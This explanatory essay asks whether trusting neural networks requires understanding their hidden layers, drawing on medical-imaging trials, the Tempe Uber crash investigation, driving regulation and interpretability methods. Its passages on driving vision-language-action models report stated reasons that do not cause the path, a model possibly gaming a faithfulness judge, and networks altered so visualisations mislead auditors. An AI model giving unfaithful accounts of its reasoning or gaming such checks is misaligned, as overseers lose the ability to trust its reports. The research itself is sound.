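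Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think explanations of this quality should not decide whether a hospital may use a network. They review current techniques and describe how each can mislead a doctor making a decision about an individual patient. Until something better exists, they recommend thorough validation, both at the hospital that supplied the training data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. DeGrave and colleagues concluded the opposite from their X-ray study, and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use.

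In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states, showed each one six AI predictions about patients, and randomly decided whether to include explanations. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased.

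Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians used the standard model and its explanations, compared with working alone. It fell by 11.3 points with the biased model, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says these explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so they were not at fault in the way that Saporta's heat maps may have been. Clinicians could see evidence of a shortcut but mostly did not act on it.

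Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review also covers a survey of 97 clinicians who rated Grad-CAM highly for clarity and trust. These ratings show that doctors find its heat maps convincing, which is a drawback if the maps are wrong. Only eight of the studies in the review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

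Other studies have found that explanations help. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images with 96.7% accuracy without heat maps and 99.9% with them. But they read every image without the heat map first, so some of the gain may come from a second look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but the study only included cases where the system's advice was correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will always help in such a study. The result from Jabbour and colleagues is more relevant because they included wrong advice, which explanations are supposed to help people notice.

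These studies leave open whether knowledge of the hidden layers would show that a network is right for the right reasons, because no one had such knowledge to give the clinicians. The experiments do challenge Qi and colleagues' picture of a doctor who checks the reasoning behind each prediction. A doctor with a waiting patient may be the wrong person for that job. DeGrave and colleagues found real shortcuts using the same general kind of heat maps, because they had time to compare many images and could test each suspicion by editing the X-rays. Explanations may be worth less to the people who use a network than to those who build and approve it, for whom the hidden layers would be a natural place to look.

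### Trust earned by results

The last premise is that no easier check can replace knowing the hidden layers. Editing the markers and the experiment with pneumonia rates are two counterexamples, and researchers can also search the training images for shortcuts before they train anything for clinical use. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one suspected shortcut. If such a classifier can separate the positive images from the negative ones in a dataset, the shortcut is present. In COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the classifiers could predict the diagnosis from image sharpness and contrast. They found no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Like the other tests, this one can only find shortcuts that researchers already suspect.

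The philosopher Alex John London goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors have never had to know how a treatment works before using it. They prescribed aspirin for decades before its mechanism was known, and they have long used lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding what it does. Evidence that patients did better justified these treatments. Theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to use treatments that proved useless or harmful. London concludes that explanations should not take priority over careful proof of accuracy and benefit.

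Breast cancer screening now offers evidence of the kind he asks for. In MASAI, a randomized trial in the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram in one group, as is standard. In the other group, software called Transpara, which uses a convolutional network, scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

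*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. The group with AI support had 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Both groups had a false positive rate of 1.5%. The later results were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that detection was 29% higher with AI support, at 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

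Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The most recent results concern interval cancers, which are found between two screenings and include those that the first screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI support. This difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than standard reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These results are good evidence for using the system, and obtaining them did not require knowing what any hidden unit in Transpara represents.

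However, the trial tested software working with radiologists, and at least one person still read every mammogram. It provides little evidence about how the network would perform alone.

The MASAI trial also tested only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with the newer version 2.1. The old version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the new one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the shares were about the same (45.0% and 44.5%). The update looks like an improvement, but the score determines how many radiologists read an examination, so the update would also change which examinations get a second reader. The trial did not measure the effect of that change.

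London's comparison with drugs is weakest here, because aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital and acts on broadly similar bodies, while a network's behaviour can depend on the make of the scanner. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients with 100% accuracy. They learned why only when they looked through the images and saw that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one stored its images with the colours inverted. If a hospital replaced those scanners, a network that had come to rely on the difference could suddenly fail, even if it had done well in a trial.

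Understanding the hidden layers might let a hospital foresee problems, which a trial cannot do. But retraining can move a feature to different units, so researchers might have to start again with each version. At present, hospitals can get more protection from testing each version on their own patients and monitoring the results over time.

### Networks built to be interpretable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should build models they can understand from the start, rather than trust black boxes on their results or try to explain them afterwards, the two options the dispute seems to assume. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case, she reasons, could replace it entirely. An explanation that agrees only most of the time misdescribes the model in the remaining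 cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

This is a strong argument against simplified copies of a network, but a weaker one against studies of hidden layers, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. If researchers show that a score depends on the metal token, that finding is still true even if they cannot explain the rest of the score.

Rudin also denies that models people can understand have to be less accurate. Her case is most convincing for data such as age, blood pressure and previous illnesses, where each input already means something, unlike a single pixel. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, suggest that black-box models may be common in medicine because people believe these models perform better on problems with very many inputs, such as image recognition. Even if that belief is right, a slightly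 less accurate model could be better for patients if doctors were better at noticing its mistakes. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows how much it matters whether doctors notice a model's mistakes, but it did not include a model that was interpretable by design.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. *This Looks Like That* (2019) describes one that she and several colleagues built to identify birds. It might choose a species because the head in a photograph resembles one training bird's head and the wing resembles another's. The network adds up the similarities to get its score, and a person can inspect each comparison.

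However, the comparisons happen in the last convolutional layer, and the layers before it, which are those of an ordinary convolutional network, determine which patches count as similar. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues found that faint noise and image compression could change which patches the network treated as alike, although a person would see no difference. Image compression is also among the differences between hospitals that Zech and colleagues suspect their networks used. Rudin's approach makes the last step of the decision readable, which is a real gain, but the question of whether trust requires knowing the hidden layers still applies to every step before it.

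### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes most diagnostic software as high-risk because it already needs an outside assessment under EU rules for medical devices. Under Article 13, the makers of a high-risk system must design it so that users can interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may fail. The instructions must also cover any information the system can provide to help explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

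Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, in listed uses such as hiring, credit and the triage of emergency patients. A network that reads X-rays is normally classed as high-risk for a different reason, so the right normally does not cover it. Where the right does apply, the person can ask what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were, which a hospital could explain without mentioning the network's hidden units.

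These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, so it should apply to medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell. Babic and colleagues note that a substantial share of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by 2021 were black boxes, many of them deep networks, so the agency has not made an explanation a condition of approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asks manufacturers to describe a device's model and training data, show how the device performs in different groups of patients, and plan how they will monitor it after release. In transparency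 principles published in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators ask manufacturers to tell users about a model's logic when that information is available.

One American rule comes closer to requiring reasons. Since 2016, some software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so convolutional networks that read scans do not qualify.

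Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that regulators' guidance has suggested explanations could limit the harm from biased models, although nobody had shown that they do. Her experiment is a reason for regulators to be careful with that suggestion. Neither the EU's articles nor the FDA's guidance requires anyone to know what the hidden layers of a medical network represent.

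## Does trust in self-driving cars require knowing the hidden layers?

A car at 45 miles per hour covers about 20 metres every second, so its passengers cannot read an explanation of a steering decision before the car acts on it. Researchers nevertheless make much the same argument about cars as about medicine. Azfar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception*, write that deep networks are so hard to explain that nobody can validate them for critical uses such as driving. If they are right, it is the people who work on the car before or after the drive, rather than its passengers, who lack an explanation they need.

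Engineers need to know which part of the system fails and under what conditions, so they can fix it. Approval authorities need evidence that the car will be safe in untested situations. After a crash, investigators have to reconstruct what the system detected, what it did and what would have prevented the collision. A court has to decide who is responsible, so it also needs to know who made each design choice and what they knew about the risks. These people have weeks or months to study a decision, but how much they can learn depends on how the car's software is built.

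### Modular systems and PilotNet

In a modular driving system, one part finds and labels objects in the sensor data, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path around them. The first part may contain a convolutional network whose hidden layers are as hard to interpret as AlexNet's. But its output is a list of objects with labels, positions and speeds. People defined what these values mean, and the car can store the list.

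*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an end-to-end system that NVIDIA built, later named PilotNet. It is a convolutional network that turns images from one front-facing camera directly into steering commands. It has a fixed layer that normalizes the image, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, with about 250,000 weights in total, roughly 1/240 as many as AlexNet. Its output is a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. The output is 0.02 for a right turn with a radius of 50 metres, negative for a left turn and 0 for driving straight ahead.

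The training images came from about 72 hours of human driving, and the loss was the squared difference between the network's steering command and the driver's. Human drivers rarely stray far from their lane, so the researchers added shifted and rotated images, paired with commands that would bring the car back within two seconds. The researchers did not label lane markings in the images. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

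Bojarski and his team deliberately left out the intermediate labels. They argue that engineers choose goals such as lane detection because people can interpret them easily, which does not guarantee the best driving. They expected a network that learned its own intermediate steps to perform better, though they did not compare PilotNet with a modular system. They also point out that nobody can cleanly divide PilotNet into a part that extracts features and a part that steers. An engineer who wants to know what went wrong between the pixels and the steering therefore has only the hidden layers to examine.

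Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, tried to find out which parts of the image determine PilotNet's steering, both to improve the system and to assure people that it was using the right cues. Their method averages the activations of all units in each convolutional layer to get one map per layer. It enlarges the last layer's map to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. A region stands out in the result only if it produced strong activations in every layer.

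In the researchers' examples, the method highlighted lane lines, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the cars parked along the side. It mostly ignored a pedestrian crossing line, which runs across the road and does not help with steering. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a type the researchers believed was absent from the training images.

The researchers then tested the highlighted regions on 200 images. They widened each region by 30 pixels and shifted it sideways, leaving the rest of the picture in place. This changed the steering command almost as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

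Like swapping the markers on chest X-rays, this test is better evidence than a heat map alone. But it shows which parts of the image matter, not what the hidden layers represent. Because the method averages over all units, it cannot distinguish a unit that responds to cars from one that responds to any dark horizontal edge. A network that relied on such edges would pass the test and could still fail on a pale car in bright sunlight. The published results are also medians, so they could look the same if the network steered by something irrelevant in a few of the 200 images, the cases that would matter most to an approval authority.

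### What investigators needed after the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, published what the system had recorded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a detailed account of how a modular system failed.

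The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Logged label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
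| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary.

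The software did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when braking within the limits Uber had set could no longer prevent the crash. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alarm and started a plan to slow the car gradually. It was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

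The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

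The investigators reached these conclusions from the labels, the predicted paths, the rules that people had written and a video of the operator, without needing activations in a hidden layer. Uber could also repair the most dangerous faults without studying hidden units. It made the software keep an object's history when the label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This suggests that the changes addressed the right faults, though a company's simulation of a crash it already knows about is weak evidence of how its cars will handle other situations.

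The log does not show why the label kept changing. To find out, someone would have to study the classifier and its training data, and the answer might help prevent mistakes in other scenes.

If a system like PilotNet had been steering Uber's car, the record might have contained only video and steering commands. Investigators could not have told from it whether the network had failed to detect the woman or had detected her and steered straight on. They could still have rerun the video through the network with the woman or the bicycle edited out and compared the commands. That would have shown whether she affected the steering, but finding a general fault like the one in Uber's software would have taken many such edits.

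The case for looking inside the network is stronger before a crash. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. That driving did not lead Uber to fix the fault, although an engineer could have found the rule that discarded the history by reading the design. In an end-to-end network, a comparable rule would be spread over the weights, and nobody could read it without understanding the hidden layers. Tests do provide evidence, so Azfar and colleagues go too far in calling validation impossible, but tests are least informative about situations nobody thought to include.

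### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving systems, called vision-language-action models, generate a written reason for each manoeuvre before carrying it out. They combine a language model that accepts images with a component that computes the car's path. Because these models are built on transformers, results about them do not apply to convolutional networks such as PilotNet.

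*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA, describes a model that writes one sentence linking a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The model then outputs a path for about the next six seconds. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 45 miles per hour travels two metres. NVIDIA presents the sentences as a way to make driving decisions interpretable.

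One reason to doubt that such a sentence explains the path is how the model learned to write it. People verified roughly a tenth of the training sentences, while models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the others from recordings of human driving. The training sentences therefore describe why a human driver probably acted, and contain nothing about Alpamayo's own hidden layers. NVIDIA later added training that rewards agreement between the reason and the path, and reports a 37% improvement in agreement on its own measure.

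The other reason is the architecture. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the component that computes the path has access to both the sentence and everything the language model has stored about the images. It can therefore compute a path from the images without using the sentence. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that in some other models, the path does not explicitly depend on the written reasoning.

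Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by rewriting the models' stated reasons. For example, they might change a reason for moving left around a truck into one for moving right, keep the images the same, and have the model compute a new path. Any change of wording can disturb a model, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

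Changing the meaning of a model's stated reasons had the largest effect in the newer Alpamayo-1.5, where it was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras is a drastic step, and changing the meaning moved the end of the path an average of about two metres more than paraphrasing did, so Alpamayo-1.5 does use its stated reasons to some extent. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, much more than changing its meaning did.

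The researchers also checked whether each unedited reason matched the path that followed. When AutoVLA's reason mentioned a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. The measure may explain part of this low score, because a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. But on the recordings used for Alpamayo, AutoVLA's path matched its reason in 66 of 74 scenes, almost as high a rate as in its first test.

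AutoVLA's reasons predict its path well, but changing their content has little effect on the path. The model most likely derives both from the same images, so the reasons can agree with the path without causing it. A crash investigator who read such a reason would have a plausible account that might leave out what the path depended on.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation across models. They asked driving models questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red, and had them predict paths for the altered scenes. Models that answered more questions correctly did not predict better paths. However, the study included only ten driving models, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

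Developers may be able to train models to give more faithful reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a driving model that is rewarded in training when a second model judges its reasoning faithful. But the driving model could learn to write reasons that the second model rates as faithful even when they aren't. Researchers could check for this by editing the reasons, as Manalu and colleagues did.

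### Duties to record, to argue and to explain

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026. According to UN News (2026), the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their tests are credible, and monitor and report how their cars perform on the road. Each car must store safety-relevant data.

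The duty to store data would help investigators after a crash like the one in Tempe, but how much depends on what the car has to store, which the industry is already arguing about. CLEPA, the European association of car-part suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. A car can record labelled objects only if its system produces them, so the same duty could yield much less information from an end-to-end network.

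Manufacturers must also present a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for one of the two UN instruments, lists simulations, track tests and tests on real roads as the required kinds of validation. At a meeting in March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

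The United Kingdom supports the UN rules, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. Its own Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, not to assign blame.

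American law also separates investigation from blame. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash notes that courts may not use any part of such a report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Someone suing over a crash therefore has to establish independently what the car recorded and why it acted as it did, so access to the data matters even after the NTSB has investigated.

A manufacturer can record data, argue that its car is safe and report incidents without knowing what any hidden unit in the network represents. If it did know, it could include that knowledge in its safety case. The maker of an end-to-end system would have the most reason to do so, because it has no intermediate labels to show the authorities.

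## What a hidden layer responds to, contains and uses

The question "What does this hidden unit represent?" can mean at least four things: what makes the unit respond, what information people could read from its layer, what the rest of the network does with its activations, and how the earlier layers produce them. A carmaker describing a unit in its safety case would first have to decide which of these it needed to know. Each question needs its own methods, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. All four apply to directions as well as to single units, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for both.

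### Four answers for one small network

The three-unit version of the two-pixel network is small enough that a reader can answer all four questions by hand. Its score is 3A − C + D, where A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and C and D copy the left and right pixels.

| Pixels | A | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) | 7 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| (109, 102) | 7 | 109 | 102 | 14 |
| (2, 9) | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Unit C responds to brightness on the left. The layer as a whole contains all the information in the image, including its overall brightness, C + D. But the network doesn't use overall brightness, because adding 100 to each pixel raises C + D by 200 and leaves the score at 14.

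We can also remove overall brightness from the layer by subtracting the average of C and D from each. For the pixels (9, 2), this changes C and D from 9 and 2 to 3.5 and −3.5, which add up to zero. The score is still 21 − 3.5 − 3.5 = 14. If we set C alone to zero, however, the score rises to 21 + 2 = 23. The network therefore uses unit C, but not the brightness that C helps to store.

The recorded values alone are also not enough to determine how the network computes a response. In the two versions of this network, one unit and a weighted sum of three units respond to a rise in brightness in exactly the same way.

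### What makes a unit respond

The simplest way to study a unit's response is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. Zeiler and Fergus did this for a slightly modified AlexNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), collecting the nine image patches that most strongly activated each unit they examined. Second-layer units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer units to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer units responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and some fifth-layer units to whole objects such as keyboards.

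It is not always obvious what the patches have in common. For one fifth-layer unit, they appeared to share almost nothing. Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in the layer to zero and projected this unit's activation back through the layers below. At each step they used the same filters, flipped, and undid the pooling by returning each value to its original position. The resulting picture emphasizes the parts of the patch that contributed to the activation. For this unit, it showed the grass that all the patches contained behind their different objects.

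Their projection passes through the earlier layers, so it also gives some evidence of how those layers build the response. But the result is an image, which does not show which fourth-layer units took part or how the network combined them. To find that out, researchers have to follow the weights from unit to unit, as some have done for units that detect curves.

A collection of photographs limits what this method can find. If wheels appear only on vehicles, the strongest patches for a wheel unit and for a vehicle unit may look alike. The alternative is to synthesize an image, as Chollet did for units in Xception. His method, gradient ascent, changes the pixels x in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the unit's activation a:

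x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η sets the size of the step. For unit A, once it is active, the gradient is (1, −1), so each step brightens the left pixel and darkens the right one until they reach the limits of the scale at (255, 0). For real networks, researchers add rules that keep the picture from turning into noise, and a version that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017 became the standard.

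The image that maximizes a unit's activation reveals little about its other responses. Compare A with a new unit,

A′ = (255/55) · max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 200).

Unit A and the new unit both have a minimum activation of 0 and reach their maximum, 255, for the pixels (255, 0), so gradient ascent would give the same picture for each. But for the pixels (100, 20), A's activation is 80 and the new unit's is 0. The new unit would almost never respond to ordinary photographs, because their neighbouring pixels seldom differ enough to activate it.

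Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a general version of this. There is no guarantee that we can predict whether a unit's response to a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum, even if we know its highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them, unless we also know a great deal about the function the unit computes. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so it does not show how often these images are misleading for units in trained networks.

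Geirhos and colleagues tested an unaltered Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. They synthesized images for units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known category, and compared the activations these images caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the layers, synthesized images scored close to 0. In those layers, a synthesized cat and a photograph of a cat caused activations about as different as those caused by photographs of a cat and an airplane. The similarity increased only in the last third.

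Some difference from photographs is harmless, because a synthesized image may show the right object in unusual colours and textures. But the difference persisted in the middle layers, where researchers expect units to respond to parts of objects. The synthesized images can therefore activate a unit through different processing than photographs do. The test covered units in the last layer, so the results could be better or worse for hidden units, whose correct interpretation nobody knows in advance.

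Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized images to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always looking at real photographs as well. They also altered networks so that the synthesized images showed patterns they chose, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Such images are therefore poor evidence when an authority receives a network from its manufacturer.

### What information a layer contains

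A layer can contain information that no single unit reveals. One way to find out how much is to try to rebuild the photograph from its activations, which is called inversion. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. They recorded the activations Φ(x₀) that a photograph x₀ produced in one layer, then started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until the new image x produced nearly the same activations. Leaving out some scaling, each adjustment reduced the quantity

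‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x).

The first term measures how much the two sets of activations differ. The second penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, because many images can fit the same activations. In the two-unit version of the small network, the activations A = 7 and B = 0 fit the pixels (9, 2), (7, 0) and (107, 100) equally well, because the hidden layer has lost the overall brightness. In the three-unit version, only (9, 2) fits.

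The images that Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered from the five convolutional layers still looked like the original photograph, though they became blurrier with depth. Images from the fully connected layers contained familiar parts in a new arrangement, so a single flamingo could appear as several, in different places and sizes. The researchers also tested an abstract pattern that belongs to none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and its distinctive features survived in every layer. Training had not required the network to preserve that pattern, which suggests that layers carry much information only because nothing removed it.

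The penalty partly determines how the recovered images look. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made it much weaker, the images matched the activations very accurately but barely resembled anything in nature. The mismatch is measured between activations, not pixels, so an image can have a low mismatch without looking like the original. The final layer's images looked least like the originals, but their average mismatch was only 8.5%, compared with 20.1% for conv5 after the rectifier.

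Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from the layers of a network trained on ImageNet. It could recover a photograph's colours and rough outlines from the higher layers, and even from the output probabilities. The second network can also learn what photographs usually look like, so some of what it recovers may be informed guessing. For example, it could guess that a flamingo is pink from the label alone.

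Inversion recovers whole images, while a probe tests for one property, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel. A probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations as input. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a direction and b is a constant, and classifies the property as present if the result is positive. Researchers train it by adjusting w and b on labelled examples, without changing the network.

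A linear probe tests whether information is both present and available in a simple form. Suppose we want to know whether the two pixels differ by more than 5. No linear probe on the pixels can determine this. The correct answer is yes for the images (9, 2) and (2, 9), but no for the image halfway between them, (5.5, 5.5). A linear probe's output for the halfway image is always the average of its outputs for the other two, so if both of those are above the threshold for yes, the average is too. A linear probe on the hidden units A and B can determine it, because A + B equals the size of the difference.

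*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio as showing that categories become easier to read with linear probes in deeper layers. Later layers put what they receive into a form that a weighted sum can separate. They add no information about the photograph, since they compute everything from the layers before them.

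A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In the three-unit network, a probe could read overall brightness perfectly from C + D, yet the score does not depend on brightness. A probe that identified the hospital from a pneumonia network's activations would not show that the pneumonia score depended on the hospital. Zech and colleagues needed their experiment with different pneumonia rates to show that. A probe's success may not even be due to the network's training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites Alain and Bengio among the evidence that networks with random weights already produce representations useful for classification. A probe on a trained network therefore needs a comparison with the same probe on an untrained one.

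### Which units the network uses

Strong activation is also a poor guide to what the network uses. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the activity of the most active fifth-layer unit and the probability of the correct label. In a photograph of a car, the unit responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability changed most when the square covered the wheel. In another photograph, the most active unit responded to people's faces, but the label depended on a dog.

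In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) ranked the 4,096 units of VGG16's first fully connected layer for a given category, once by average activation and once by influence, which is the average change in the category's output for a small change in the unit's activation. They then kept only the top units from each list in turn and set the others to zero. The full network recognized 14% of the chainsaws in their test, compared with 71% for the best selection by influence and 21% for the best selection by activation. The three results ranked in the same order for the other four categories they tried. Matching the full network on a category took as few as 1% of the units when they were chosen by influence, but at least half when they were chosen by activation.

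Ablation means setting units to zero or another fixed value and measuring what changes. It tests what the network uses more directly than a probe or a picture does, because it intervenes in the network. But researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from it about whether units that respond to one category are important.

Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was with an index from neuroscience,

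(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. If a unit averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else, its index is 4/8 = 0.5. An index of 1 means that it responds to a single category only, and 0 that it responds equally to all of them.

They then removed units one at a time and measured the change in loss on test images. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on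 ImageNet, removing selective units was no more damaging than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying networks through such units, or through the images that maximize their activation, could be misleading.

The index used by Morcos and colleagues measures selectivity for categories, not features. Six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10 are animals. A unit that responded equally to all six and to nothing else would be a perfect animal detector, but its index would be only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to units selective for features.

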